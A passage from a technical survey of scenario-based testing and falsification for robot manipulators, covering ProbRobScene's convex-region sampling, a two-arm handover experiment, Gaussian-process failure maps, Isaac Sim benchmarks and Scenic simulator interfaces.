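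In the vacuum's room, the gaps around the couch and the coffee table would be natural values to mark, since a few centimetres there determine whether the vacuum gets through. The number of toys would be harder to search over because a loop in Scenic can't depend on a random value, so the search would have to switch between separate versions of the program.

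## ProbRobScene and the two-arm handover

Tabletop scenes are hard to sample because several relations have to hold at once. For example, a tester may want a tray wholly on the table, in front of the robot and to the left of a glass, but only a tiny fraction of the positions in the room satisfy all three relations. Before version 3.0, Scenic let only one specifier set the tray's position, so the tester had to write the other relations as requirements, and the sampler discarded more draws.

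ProbRobScene (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2021) is a language for three-dimensional manipulation scenes. It builds on Scenic's specifiers but accepts several positional relations for one object. It computes the region where all the relations hold, then draws positions only from that region. Innes and Ramamoorthy liken the language to QuickCheck, a Haskell testing tool that generates 100 random inputs meeting the user's constraints and reports how many pass.

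### Turning relations into inequalities

This invented line places the tray:

```
tray = Tray completely on table, ahead of robot, left of glass
```

"Ahead of robot" allows every point in front of a plane through the robot's front face. A region on one side of a plane is called a *half-space*. "Left of glass" gives a second half-space, whereas Scenic's "left of" puts the object at a single point beside the glass. "On table" gives the rectangle of the tabletop, and "completely" shrinks that rectangle so the tray can't overhang.

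All these regions are *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Any convex region with flat sides is the overlap of finitely many half-spaces, each described by a single inequality. If the rows of a matrix A hold the directions of the planes and a list b holds their limits, the region consists of all points x with Ax ≤ b.

Take a cuboid that measures 3 by 2 by 1 and has its centre at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It runs from −1 to 2 in x, from −0.5 to 1.5 in y and from 0 to 1 in z, which gives six rows:

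| Row of A | Limit in b | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | 1 | x ≥ −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | x ≤ 2 |
| (0, −1, 0) | 0.5 | y ≥ −0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | y ≤ 1.5 |
| (0, 0, −1) | 0 | z ≥ 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | z ≤ 1 |

Innes and Ramamoorthy use the same cuboid as their example, but the matrix in their paper is wrong. It requires x to be at least 3.5 and at most 2.5, so no point satisfies it. The constants are the centre plus or minus a full side instead of half a side, and their order and signs are also wrong. The experiment below produced valid scenes, so the error is probably in the paper and not in the software.

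To combine two regions, the sampler stacks their rows. Suppose a slanted wall cuts across the cuboid, so that x + y must be at most 2. The wall adds a seventh row, (1, 1, 0), with limit 2. The point (1.5, 0, 0.5) passes all seven tests, but (1.5, 1, 0.5), which is also in the cuboid, fails the seventh because 1.5 + 1 is more than 2. The same procedure works for any pair of convex regions, so the software doesn't need special code for a cuboid meeting a plane or a rectangle meeting a half-space.

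"Completely on" takes one more calculation, known as *erosion*. The sampler chooses only the position of the tray's centre, so it needs the set of centres for which every point of the tray stays inside the region. For each row of A, it works out how far the object extends from its centre in that row's direction, and lowers the limit by that amount:

new limit for row i = bᵢ − the maximum of Aᵢ · y over all points y of the object, measured from its centre.

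Finding that maximum is a small linear program, a type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly. For an axis-aligned cube with sides of 0.4, the maximum in the x direction is 0.2, so x ≤ 2 becomes x ≤ 1.8. In the direction of the slanted wall it is 0.4, because the corner nearest the wall adds 0.2 in both x and y, so x + y ≤ 2 becomes x + y ≤ 1.6. The rows don't change, so the sampler can still stack the eroded region with others. If the cube turns 45 degrees about its vertical axis, both limits become about 1.72. The sampler therefore needs an object's size and angle before it can compute where the object fits.

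Erosion is a more exact version of Scenic's containment pruning. For the table in the 4 m by 4 m room, pruning removed the same 0.4 m strip along every wall. Erosion removes 0.6 m at the two walls facing the table's ends and 0.4 m at the other two, so the table fits at every remaining position.

### Drawing a point

The sampler still has to draw a point from the region. It could draw from the smallest upright box around the region and discard points that fall outside, but Innes and Ramamoorthy expect a region in three dimensions to fill only a tiny part of its box. They use an existing method called *hit-and-run sampling* instead:

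1. Start at any point inside the region.
2. Choose a random direction. (Drawing three numbers from a bell curve and scaling the result to length 1 makes all directions equally likely.)
3. Find where the line through the point in that direction leaves the region on either side.
4. Move to a uniformly random point on the line between those two exits, and repeat from there.

The inequalities make the third step easy. In the cuboid with the slanted wall, suppose the walk is at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Going forwards, it would reach the limit on y after 1.25 units and the limit on x after 2.5, but the slanted wall stops it after 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Going backwards, it first meets a wall after 1.25. The next point is therefore drawn uniformly from the segment between 1.25 units back and 0.71 units forward. If the draw is 0.5 forward, the walk moves to (0.8, 0.9, 0.5).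 On a flat region such as a tabletop, the directions must lie in the plane, because any other line leaves the region at once.

Innes and Ramamoorthy say the procedure is guaranteed to yield a uniform point, with a number of steps that grows as the cube of the dimension. Strictly, the walk only approaches the uniform distribution as it gets longer. In *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, Zhang (2026) proves a better bound, roughly the square of the dimension, provided that the region is equally spread out in every direction and the starting point comes from a distribution that is nowhere too concentrated compared with the uniform one. A walk from one fixed point doesn't meet the second condition, but Zhang cites an older result by Lovász and Vempala that covers that case with a weaker guarantee.

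For a table, the shape of the region probably matters more than the exponent. On a shelf 1 m long and 2 cm deep, only about one direction in 80 gives a line that runs from end to end, and most steps cover a few centimetres. If the software stops after a few dozen steps, the cup may still be near its starting point, and the tests will cover one end of the shelf better than the other.

Hit-and-run isn't always necessary. The cuboid with the slanted wall fills 81 percent of its box, so drawing from the box would waste about one draw in five. Hit-and-run is more useful for long, thin regions that run diagonally.

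The choice of sampler can also change which scenes are likely. ProbRobScene places objects one after another, whereas rejection sampling draws the whole scene and then keeps or discards it. Suppose the glass can stand anywhere on the table and the tray must be to its left. If we ignore the objects' sizes, ProbRobScene puts the glass in the left half of the table in 50 percent of scenes. Rejection sampling does so in 25 percent, because the requirement shifts the glass towards positions that leave room for the tray, much as the knife requirement did in the Scenic program.

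### 100 handovers

Innes and Ramamoorthy tried the language on a simulated table with two Franka Emika Panda arms, a common research robot. Their program places a tray on each side of the table, puts a cube at a random spot on the left tray, and hangs a camera about 2 m up, with 10 cm of random variation either way along each axis. (The program says the first tray is "left of" the table. By the language's own rule for "ahead of", that would put the tray past the table's edge, so it evidently means the left part of the table.)

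The left arm has to pick up the cube and drop it within reach of the right arm, which then puts it in the right tray. The two arms never hold the cube at the same time. The controller finds the cube in the camera image with an off-the-shelf blob detector, plans a path to a point just above it, and follows that path without correcting it on the way. A run counts as a success if the cube is in the right tray at the end. The researchers ran 100 sampled scenes and labelled each failure with its cause:

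| Result | Scenes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 74 | The cube ended in the right tray |
| Perception fault | 13 | Part of the arm hid the cube, or the cube was partly outside the camera's view |
| No path | 8 | The cube was too far from the gripper or too close to the arm's base |
| Poor grip | 5 | The cube lay against a corner of the tray |

As with the vacuum's 150 rooms, nothing steered the tests towards failure, so the 26 failures in 100 runs are a fair estimate of how often this controller fails on scenes from this program. With only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 36 percent. The labels were probably more useful to the controller's designers than the rate, because they point to separate repairs, such as moving the arm out of the camera's view before taking a picture.

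The researchers also drew 100 scenes from the same program by naive rejection sampling, which checks every relation only after drawing a scene. It discarded an average of 212.85 draws per valid scene: 107.95 because an object was on the wrong side of another, 98.45 because objects collided, and 6.45 because something wasn't fully contained. The new sampler discarded none in the experiment.

These numbers overstate the practical saving because they count draws, not seconds. Fremont and colleagues reported that a few hundred draws took Scenic only a few seconds, and a robot simulation can easily take longer than that. The comparison also leaves out Scenic's pruning, so it doesn't measure ProbRobScene against Scenic itself. The new sampler is more useful for larger scenes. If one program described two such tables side by side, and any violation meant redrawing everything, naive rejection would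 need about 46,000 draws per valid scene.

### Collisions

ProbRobScene doesn't compute the space that other objects leave free, so it still has to discard a scene when two objects with overlapping regions collide. It doesn't compute this space because the space may not be convex, and a set of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b can describe only convex regions. If a mug sits in the middle of a table, for example, a straight line between free points on opposite sides can pass through the mug.

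Collisions accounted for almost half of the discarded draws under naive rejection, but none under the new sampler. This is probably because the program keeps the two trays on opposite sides of the table, so objects placed in their own regions rarely collide. Collisions would be more common on a cluttered table. If a tester scatters ten mugs, each 8 cm wide, over a table of 1.2 m by 0.8 m, about one draw in three has no overlaps. With twenty mugs, this falls to roughly one in a hundred, and neither erosion nor hit-and-run helps because all the mugs share one region.

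*Steerable Scene Generation* (2025) produces manipulation scenes with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into an arrangement of objects. The software then makes each scene feasible by projection, which replaces a faulty arrangement with a nearby valid one, and by physics simulation. This repairs scenes that ProbRobScene would reject, but it also shifts probability towards arrangements in which objects barely touch. A tester who wants a failure rate for a stated distribution would have to correct for this shift.

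### Scenes that no robot could handle

Innes and Ramamoorthy present the 26 failures as edge cases that may defeat the controller, but in some of the eight "no path" scenes, the cube was too far away for the arm to reach. Any controller would have failed in those scenes, so the program caused the failures by allowing the tray to be that far away. Without the eight scenes, the success rate would be 74 out of 92, or 80 percent. Excluding all eight may be too generous, though, because the planner looked only for a path to the top of the cube, and a grasp from the side might have worked when the cube was close to the arm's base.

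A guided search would make the problem worse. An unreachable cube produces a bad score whatever the controller does, so a falsifier could use its whole budget on unreachable cubes. The tester can tighten the program, but convex regions can't express every limit on the arm's reach. The maximum reach is roughly a ball around the arm's base, which a set of flat planes can approximate. But the cube also mustn't be too close to the base, and the region that satisfies this condition is the outside of a ball, which isn't convex.

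It is also hard to tell which scenes are impossible. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let general-purpose AI models control a robot arm by writing code during the task. They examined every failure under the standard instructions of RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated manipulation tasks. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon in control, 173 of 1,200 runs failed, and the researchers attributed 121 of these failures to the benchmark. In 77 of the 121, a standard grasp couldn't hold the object, such as a pomegranate 115 mm wide when the gripper opens to 85 mm. In the other 44, the checking program rejected a correct result. For example, one program checked whether cartons were inside a closed box, although the instruction was to put them on top of it.

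Yet on the 16 tasks with unsuitable objects, the robot succeeded in 66 of 160 trials (41 percent). It put a finger through the hole of a bagel that was too wide to grasp, and it pinned the pomegranate against a heavier object and scooped it up. Bagherieh and colleagues built the system under test, so they had a reason to attribute failures to the benchmark. The robot's successes with supposedly ungraspable objects suggest that the controller caused at least some of the 77 failures.

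Another way to deal with impossible scenes is to have a second controller try each scene first. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, kept a simulated scene only if a planner could complete the task in it. The planner had information that the tested policies lacked, including ready-made grasps for the target object. Its success rate on the final scenes is 100 percent by construction, so the learned policies' failures can't all result from impossible scenes. None of the five policies in the main comparison exceeded 30 percent on any task.

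For the handover, a planner given the cube's true position would discard the scenes in which the cube was out of the arm's reach. It would keep those in which the arm hid the cube, and the tester could fairly count failures in these scenes against the controller. But the filter is limited by its planner. A planner limited to standard grasps would have discarded the bagel, and the remaining scenes would be biased towards those it can solve easily.

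A planner can also succeed by means that a safety rule forbids. Guru and colleagues' planner doesn't avoid collisions and may knock objects over on the way to its target. Its success shows that the arm can pick up the object, but not that it can do so while keeping 15 cm away from a person's hand. A tester who wants to filter scenes for the glass problem would have to run the planner under the same safety rule as the policy. Otherwise, the falsifier may report a counterexample in which the hand blocks the only route to the glass.

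## Searching for failures of robot arms with temporal logic scores

The tests of the vacuum and the two-arm handover sampled scenes at random, without using earlier results. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, use earlier results to choose each new scene. They aim to map the robustness value over all the scenes a tester allows, with as few simulations as possible. The map shows in which scenes an arm satisfies its rule by a wide margin, barely satisfies it, or breaks it.

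### Predicting the score of an untested scene

The map is a Gaussian process, the surrogate model that Bayesian optimisation also uses. It predicts the score of a new scene from the scores of past scenes and gives more weight to those nearby. A function called the *kernel* states how closely the scores of two scenes, x and x′, should agree. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = σ² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ)

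where σ² sets how widely scores vary overall, and ℓ sets how far the agreement reaches. The software picks the values of σ² and ℓ that make the past scores most likely. The experiments below use a different kernel, the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher changes.

For a new scene x, the model returns two numbers:

- the predicted score, **k**ᵀK⁻¹**y**
- the variance s²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**, which measures how uncertain the prediction is

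Here **y** lists the past scores, K is the table of kernel values for every pair of past scenes, and **k** lists the kernel values between the new scene and each past one. Suppose the only past run scored +0.5 and σ² is 1. A nearby scene with a kernel value of 0.8 gets a predicted score of +0.40 and a variance of 0.36. A distant scene with a kernel value of 0.1 gets +0.05 and a variance of 0.99, so its score is almost as uncertain as it was before the run.

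Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the past scenes lie, not on their scores, so a tester who always simulated the scene with the highest variance would spread the runs fairly evenly. That wastes simulations if the arm has the same comfortable margin over most of the table and the score changes sharply only along one edge.

### Choosing the next simulation

Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore combine the variance with an estimate of how wrong the model is. They call the result the *expected prediction error* (EPE), a measure from the literature on surrogate models:

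EPE(x) = α · e²(x) + (1 − α) · s²(x)

The next simulation goes to whichever scene has the highest EPE among a large set of candidates.

The term e²(x) is the estimated squared error of the model at x. The true error is unknown until someone simulates the scene, so the method estimates it from past runs. It removes one past run, refits the model to the others, and compares the prediction with that run's actual score. If the run scored −0.10 and the refitted model predicts +0.10, the squared error is 0.04. An untested scene gets the squared error of the nearest past scene. This assumes that neighbouring scenes have similar errors, which Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge is a strong assumption.

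The weight α balances the two terms, and the method resets it after every run:

α = 0.99 × the smaller of 1 and 0.5 × (squared error in the last run / the squared error estimated for it beforehand)

The printed formula omits the square on the actual error, evidently by mistake, since α could then be negative. If the squared error in the last run was at least twice the estimate, α is 0.99 and the next simulation goes to an area where the model's predictions have been inaccurate. If the squared error was only a fifth of the estimate, α falls to about 0.1 and the next simulation goes to a poorly explored area.

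For example, suppose scene P lies next to the badly predicted run, with e² = 0.04 and s² = 0.01, and scene Q lies in an empty part of the table, with e² = 0.001 and s² = 0.05. With α at 0.99, P's EPE is about 0.040 and Q's is about 0.001, so the tester simulates P. With α at 0.1, P's EPE is about 0.013 and Q's is about 0.045, so the tester simulates Q.

The method needs some runs before it can estimate any errors, so it starts with an evenly spread set of scenes. Standard recipes spread points evenly over a square or a cube, but the allowed scenes rarely form either shape. If a tray must stand to the left of a glass, for example, the tray's range depends on where the glass is. The method therefore converts each point's coordinates one at a time. On a table 1.2 m long, the point (0.5, 0.5) puts the glass halfway along the table, at 0.6 m, and then puts the tray halfway between the left edge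 and the glass, at 0.3 m. In earlier work with two colleagues, Innes and Ramamoorthy generated such sets of scenes automatically from a written description of the robot's surroundings, so a scenario program could supply the scenes for the starting runs.

### Why they replaced the minimum

The usual robustness value has kinks because it is computed with minima and maxima. The kinks make it harder to model with a Gaussian process, which predicts best when scores change gradually. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that they are also one reason so many falsifiers use search methods that don't need derivatives.

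Innes and Ramamoorthy use *arithmetic-geometric mean* (AGM) robustness, which Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced in 2019. AGM first scales all quantities to lie between −1 and 1 and halves each margin, so scores also lie between −1 and 1. For an "always" rule with margins η₁ to η_N at the N moments of a run, the score is

- the N-th root of (1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)…(1 + η_N), minus 1, if every margin is positive
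- the sum of the negative margins divided by N, if any margin is zero or negative

The same formulas apply to rules joined with "and", except that the average runs over the rules instead of the moments.

Runs A and B below are the two earlier runs of the glass-carrying arm, scored on the rule about the hand. In run C, the hand stays 0.18 m away throughout.

| Run | Margins in metres | Minimum | AGM |
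|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25, +0.10, +0.03, +0.15 | +0.03 | +0.066 |
| C | +0.03, +0.03, +0.03, +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.015 |
| B | +0.25, +0.07, −0.04, +0.13 | −0.04 | −0.005 |

AGM gives different scores to runs A and C, which have the same minimum. It also gives faster runs higher scores under an "eventually" rule. A successful run scores the average of its positive margins, with every other moment counted as zero. In run A, the glass is within 5 cm of its target only at the last reading, so the score is +0.005. If the glass had arrived at one second and stayed equally close, the score would be +0.015. The usual score would be +0.04 in both cases.

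Innes and Ramamoorthy also say they chose AGM because the score should be sound, meaning that its sign always matches the verdict, and smooth, meaning that similar runs get similar scores. The usual score already meets both conditions as stated. It is smooth in this sense because if every margin shifts by at most 1 cm, the minimum also shifts by at most 1 cm.

AGM fails the second condition at the border between keeping and breaking the rule, which is the part of the map the tester cares about most. If the closest approach in run A shrinks until the margin is almost zero, the AGM score is still about +0.062, but one more millimetre breaks the rule and the score drops to just below zero. AGM has the advantage of using every moment of the run. Whether this makes a better map is an open question, because Innes and Ramamoorthy left the comparison with other scores to future work.

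Another remedy keeps the minimum but fits a separate Gaussian process to each part of the specification. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (2018) tested this on simple simulated tasks, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill. This method found many more counterexamples on the car task than random sampling or a search with one model for the whole specification. In some cases, the single-model search did worse than random sampling.

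### Reaching, carrying and sliding

The three test tasks use simulated arms with seven joints, and each varies only one or two numbers:

| Task | Controller | What varies | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | A standard motion planner | The cube's position on the table | eventually(0, 1) (gripper within 0.05 m of cube) |
| Move a cube to another container | Conventional velocity control | The cube's mass, from 20 to 70 g | (if grasped, cube within 0.1 m of gripper) until(0, 30) (cube within 0.05 m of goal) |
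| Slide a puck to a target | A policy trained by reinforcement learning | The target's position | eventually(0, 2) always(0, 2) (puck within 0.1 m of target) |

The rule for the second task forbids dropping the cube before it reaches the goal. If the gripper never picks up the cube, this part holds trivially, but the run still fails because the rule also requires the cube to reach the goal. The third rule requires the puck to reach the target within two seconds and stay there for the next two.

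Innes and Ramamoorthy compared three ways of choosing scenes: at random, in an evenly spread design, and by EPE. They fitted the initial model to 50 evenly spread runs, then gave each method budgets from 10 to 200 runs in steps of 10. They judged each map by its root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true scores, at 1,000 points spread evenly over the space. The paper plots these errors and compares the methods in words, but doesn't list the values.

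It is also unclear whether all three methods started with the 50 runs. If only the EPE method did, it would have had 60 runs at a budget of 10, while the others had 10. The results make this unlikely, because at the smallest budgets the EPE method did no better on the reaching task than the evenly spread design.

On the reaching task, the EPE method had the lowest error for most budgets above 30 runs. The true map is arc-shaped because the arm can't reach cubes near the edges of the table and fails close to its own base, where it would hit itself or exceed a joint's limits. With 50 runs, the EPE map was the only one of the three to show the arc. The error of the evenly spread design went up and down as the budget grew. Adding one run shifts all its points, so its accuracy depends partly on whether points happen to land near the arc.

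The cube's mass was harder to model. From 20 to 35 g, the arm carried the cube easily and the score was flat. Above that, the cube slipped out of the gripper at different stages of the movement, so the score jumped up and down with small changes in mass. From 60 g, the arm couldn't lift the cube and the score was flat again. A standard Gaussian process assumes that the score varies equally fast everywhere, which was far from true here. The EPE method and the evenly spread design performed about equally well, and both beat random choice. With 50 starting runs over a range of 50 g, the tester already has about one run per gram, so a guided search can add little.

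The sliding task tested the policy on a more slippery table than it had trained on, with the friction setting lowered from 0.1 to 0.06. Both non-random methods again beat random choice, but EPE needed 50 to 60 runs to catch up with the evenly spread design before overtaking it.

The map of the slippery table, made with a budget of 60, predicted failure for targets on the right, far from the arm, because the policy hit the puck too hard and knocked it off the table. On the left, the arm could usually nudge the puck back after overshooting, but the map showed an unexpected region of failure in the top left corner. When the target was almost level with the puck along one axis but far from it along the other, the arm hit the puck hard and couldn't get behind it in time to correct the shot.

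Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest retraining the policy on trouble spots like this. They attribute the overshooting to the lower friction, but they report no map of the table with its original friction, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the change caused.

### A map or a single counterexample

A falsifier concentrates its simulations where scores are low, so its surrogate model, if it has one, may be poor where the arm does well. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that such models are useless as summaries of the whole system because they are built for optimisation. Their own method may instead spend many runs refining the map where the arm is in no danger of failing.

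For the reaching task, a map is more useful than a single failure. A falsifier could immediately return a cube placed out of the arm's reach, and the engineer would learn nothing new. The map shows which cube positions the arm can reach in time. It also shows near failures, which matter if the real table will differ slightly from the simulated one. A map can help with retraining too, because it shows how large a trouble spot is.

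For a rule that the arm must never break, such as keeping clear of a person's hand, one counterexample is enough to stop a release, and testers can map the safe scenes later. When many things vary, finding one counterexample is also easier than mapping the safe scenes. A map is simple to make for two coordinates on a table, but not for the six numbers in the glass problem.

A map can also have a low average error and still miss a small dangerous region. If its predictions are perfect except in one thousandth of the space, where they are off by 0.5, its RMSE is only about 0.016, yet the arm might hit the hand every time in that region.

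Maps are more useful when each test takes a lot of effort. Innes and Ramamoorthy concede that a budget of 200 simulations may look odd for a policy that probably trained on thousands, but they expect many policies to train in simulation and then be tested on a real robot, where someone has to reset the objects after each trial. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) takes up this use, estimating the performance of several policies on several tasks at once. It uses the results on one task to improve the estimates for related ones, and considers how much effort each experiment would take when choosing the next.

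*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies a similar approach to general-purpose manipulation policies. The tester lists the factors that may vary in a task, and a surrogate model picks the most informative combination to try. The study reports that this characterised performance accurately with at least 20 to 40 percent fewer trials than random testing. That would save 20 to 40 resets in a programme of 100 real trials, which is useful but not enough to make mapping performance across many factors practical.

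### Eight arm tasks in Isaac Sim

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, applied the falsification methods of control engineering more directly to robot arms. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls physical parts.) Two of the researchers, Jiayang Song and Lei Ma, had also worked on the 2022 study that found existing falsifiers inadequate for learned controllers in industrial control systems. The systems in that study ran in Simulink, while the 2023 paper used Isaac Sim, a physics simulator that runs many copies of a robot's surroundings at once on graphics processors.

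The benchmark has eight tasks for a Franka Emika Panda arm: reaching a point, stacking one cube on another, inserting a peg in a hole, balancing a ball on a tray, catching a thrown ball, pushing a ball into a hole, opening a door, and laying a cloth on a table. The controller receives the state of the arm and the object directly instead of estimating it from camera images.

Zhou and colleagues tried five reinforcement learning algorithms, but only two, TRPO and PPO, produced controllers that could do the tasks. Both learn only from runs of the current policy, whereas the other three reuse older data. The researchers suspect that the many simulations Isaac Sim runs in parallel produce data that is too correlated for those three, but they didn't test this explanation.

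The team ran 100 random trials for each task and controller. According to the project's *RQ2* page, both types of controller succeeded in more than 90 percent of trials on most tasks. The exceptions were the PPO controllers for inserting the peg (85 percent) and opening the door (89 percent). When the team added random noise to the controllers' actions, success fell by less than 5 percent on most tasks, but by more on tasks that need precision.

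The falsifier runs the usual loop, with the Python library RTAMT as its monitor, according to the project's *falsification framework* page. It varies only the starting position of the object or its target. Nothing disturbs the arm during the run, so the search is much simpler than one over the path of a moving hand.

The team compared random search with two other optimisers. *Nelder-Mead* keeps a set of points, one more than the number of parameters, and repeatedly replaces the worst point, usually by reflecting it through the middle of the others. *Dual annealing* combines simulated annealing with a local search. The team ran 30 falsification trials per controller, with at most 300 simulations in each, and recorded how many trials found a failure, how long they took, and how many simulations they needed.

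Dual annealing did best overall. It succeeded in one trial fewer than random search with the TRPO controllers for pushing the ball and inserting the peg, a difference too small to mean anything, and did noticeably better on other tasks. Nelder-Mead, a local method, did badly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it gets stuck because the robustness value has many local minima, where every small change raises the score. Another possible cause is that the score is flat in places, as it was for cubes under 35 g in the cube-carrying task, which leaves a local method with no direction to follow.

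The controllers' success rates indicate how easily random search should find failures. A controller that fails in 15 of 100 random scenes, as PPO did with the peg, should fail after about seven random simulations on average. Even with a failure rate of 1 in 100, random search would usually find a failure within 300 simulations. So if the falsifier uses the same rule and range of scenes as the success test, failures in such controllers are easy to find, and the number of simulations an optimiser needs is a better measure of it than the number of trials in which it finds a failure. An optimiser can succeed in many more trials than random search only if failures are much rarer than 1 in 100.

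Small gains over random search aren't unusual for learned controllers. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) combined a rough simulator with an accurate one that needs more computation, and tested controllers on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. In one comparison, the lowest robustness value averaged −0.1023 for the new method, −0.0994 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation and −0.0980 for random search. The new method's main advantage was that it needed less computation, because it could run some of its tests in the rough simulator.

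Zhou and colleagues conclude that falsifiers can find failures even in well-trained controllers. They also warn that a high reward in training doesn't guarantee success at the task, because the reward is a separate formula that may give high values to behaviour the specification forbids. These findings are compatible with the 2022 study, which covered different systems and judged how efficiently falsifiers worked on them. A falsifier can do poorly at finding rare failures in an industrial controller and still find the failures of an arm that drops something in one run out of ten.

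A falsifier can also find mistakes in the monitor instead of failures of the arm, because it cannot distinguish a real failure from one the monitor reports wrongly. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) tested the programs that decide whether a simulated arm has completed its task, using specially designed simulations and inspecting the scenes from several angles. Re-scoring recorded runs with repaired checkers showed that errors in the original programs had affected published success rates. An engineer who receives a counterexample should therefore watch the recording before changing the controller.

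The controllers in the 2023 results each learned one task and received exact positions. Recent failure searches on arms often target vision-language-action models, which work from camera images and written instructions, so testers can also vary lighting, textures and wording. Zhou and colleagues planned to add optimisers from Breach and S-TaLiRo to their tool. They also built a test platform with two real Panda arms to study how well Isaac Sim matches reality.

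## Connecting Scenic to home-robot and arm simulators

Scenic can place a glass on a table, but a physics simulator has to compute whether the glass slips when a gripper closes on it. Each simulator needs its own *interface*, the software that translates Scenic's objects and actions into the simulator's commands and reads back the results. The vacuum test used Webots, for which Scenic already had an interface. Many researchers who work on home robots and arms use other simulators, and several developers have tried to connect Scenic to them.

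### What an interface has to do

Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* divides the job into two parts. The developer writes a Scenic library that describes the simulator's world, for instance a Glass class with the dimensions of the simulator's own glass, and then writes the code that runs sampled scenes in the simulator. For scenes in which things move, the reference page for Scenic's simulator interfaces requires three functions:

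- *createObjectInSimulator* adds one sampled object to the simulator.
- *step* advances the simulator's physics by one time step.
- *getProperties* reads an object's current position and other properties back into Scenic.

The first runs once for each object at the start. The other two run at every time step, after Scenic applies the actions that the behaviours chose. In the glass problem, the hand waits to move until the glass is within half a metre. Without the third, Scenic would have only the glass's starting position, so the hand would never move.

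The data Scenic reads back also limit what a monitor can check. By default, Scenic records only the position of each object at each step. If the interface reports the position of an arm's base as the arm's position, the recorded position never changes, and the monitor can't measure how close the gripper came to the hand. The developer has to make the gripper's position available as a property, and the tester has to add a "record" statement for it.

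Scenic can also save a run and replay it, which helps engineers study a counterexample. Some simulators give slightly different results each time, so engineers can set Scenic to store every changing property and report an error if the replay differs from the original. The extra data take up about 100 bytes per object per step.

### Static scenes for Gazebo

Gazebo is a general-purpose simulator popular with users of ROS (Robot Operating System), a framework in which the separate programs that run a robot exchange messages. A developer can write one Scenic library for the cars and roads of a driving simulator, but Gazebo users simulate anything from tractors to warehouse shelves, so *GzScenic* generates the library automatically. The tester lists the models a scene may contain, and the tool computes a rectangle around each one, because Scenic could only use flat rectangles in 2021. Only 12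 of the 283 models packaged with Gazebo used a shape that the tool couldn't handle.

The worked example in *GzScenic* is a scene for Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The scene has an 8 m by 8 m room with a café table, a second table in a smaller walled area, a bookshelf at a random point along one wall, and a lamp at a random spot in one part of the room. *GzScenic* writes the sampled scene as a Gazebo file and lists the robot's starting position and any waypoints in a separate file.

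The tool passes no actions to the robot and reads nothing back, so the tester needs another program to make Fetch carry out its task and record what happens. To put a cube on the table, the tester also had to set the cube's height by hand and turn off collision checking for both the cube and the table. Scenic could then put two such cubes in the same place.

### Three demonstrations at ROSCon

In *Scenic for ROS*, presented at the ROS developer conference ROSCon, Torfah, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed an interface that also handles movement. Scenic sends the positions of new objects and the robot's next actions through ROS messages. Gazebo places the objects, carries out the actions, and returns the state of the simulated world, also through ROS.

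Torfah and colleagues used Gazebo to test the Toyota Human Support Robot, which had to fetch a bottle of water in a corridor. The scenario program varied the layout of the corridor and its chairs. They list two kinds of failure: the robot didn't avoid chairs when it moved backwards, and it struggled to plan a path. The first looks like a real defect that an engineer could fix. The second is harder to interpret, because randomly placed chairs can block a corridor completely.

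The second demonstration used a Franka Emika Panda arm in Webots. Its controller, trained by reinforcement learning on scenes from Scenic, had to move the arm to a target without touching an obstacle. The falsifier found that targets just beyond the obstacle were the hardest. An engineer might have guessed this, since the arm has to go around the obstacle and then turn back towards the target. Engineers can use the finding to choose extra training scenes, but they can't tell from it how often the arm fails there or whether another controller would do better.

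The third comes closest to the problem of the glass and the hand. It ran in Habitat, Meta's simulator for home robots, with a four-legged Spot robot, a Fetch robot and a simulated person:

1. Spot has to pick up a box from a bed while the person reaches around the box.
2. The person walks to the living room, and Spot has to deliver the box there.
3. A second robot walks back and forth outside the living room, and Spot has to avoid it on the way.

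In some runs, Spot never left for the living room because its navigation software couldn't find a path, so those runs tested the reaching hand but not the second robot. A safety rule also needs a task rule beside it, because a monitor that checked only the distance to the second robot would give Spot a high score for staying in the bedroom.

These conference slides cite no paper for any of the three demonstrations and omit the number of runs, the failure rates, the sampler, and the distance at which Spot counts as too close to the person. They do give figures for Boeing's experimental taxiing system, where retraining on new Scenic images cut the share of runs that broke the rule from 45 to 17 percent. The robot demonstrations are good evidence that Scenic can drive these simulators and that the tests turn up failures, but not that guided search finds failures sooner than random sampling.

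Other testers would also have had trouble repeating them. As of September 2025, Scenic's *Supported Simulators* page listed Webots but neither Gazebo nor Habitat.

### The RoboSuite prototype

RoboSuite is a framework for simulating robot arms, built on the MuJoCo physics engine. Sahil Mandi connected Scenic to it in 2025 through Google Summer of Code, mentored by Daniel Fremont and Eric Vin of the Scenic team. Mandi's *Introducing Scenic-RoboSuite Interface* describes an initial version that could place objects but not read the simulator's state. *Scenic-RoboSuite Integration*, also by Mandi, describes the first working prototype, which followed in September.

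The two programs need information in opposite orders. Scenic has to have the shapes of the table and the cube before it can choose a position where the cube rests on the table without overlapping anything. RoboSuite has the finished shapes only after it has assembled the scene, and it expects a complete description, including the cube's position, before it starts. The prototype gets around this by building the scene twice:

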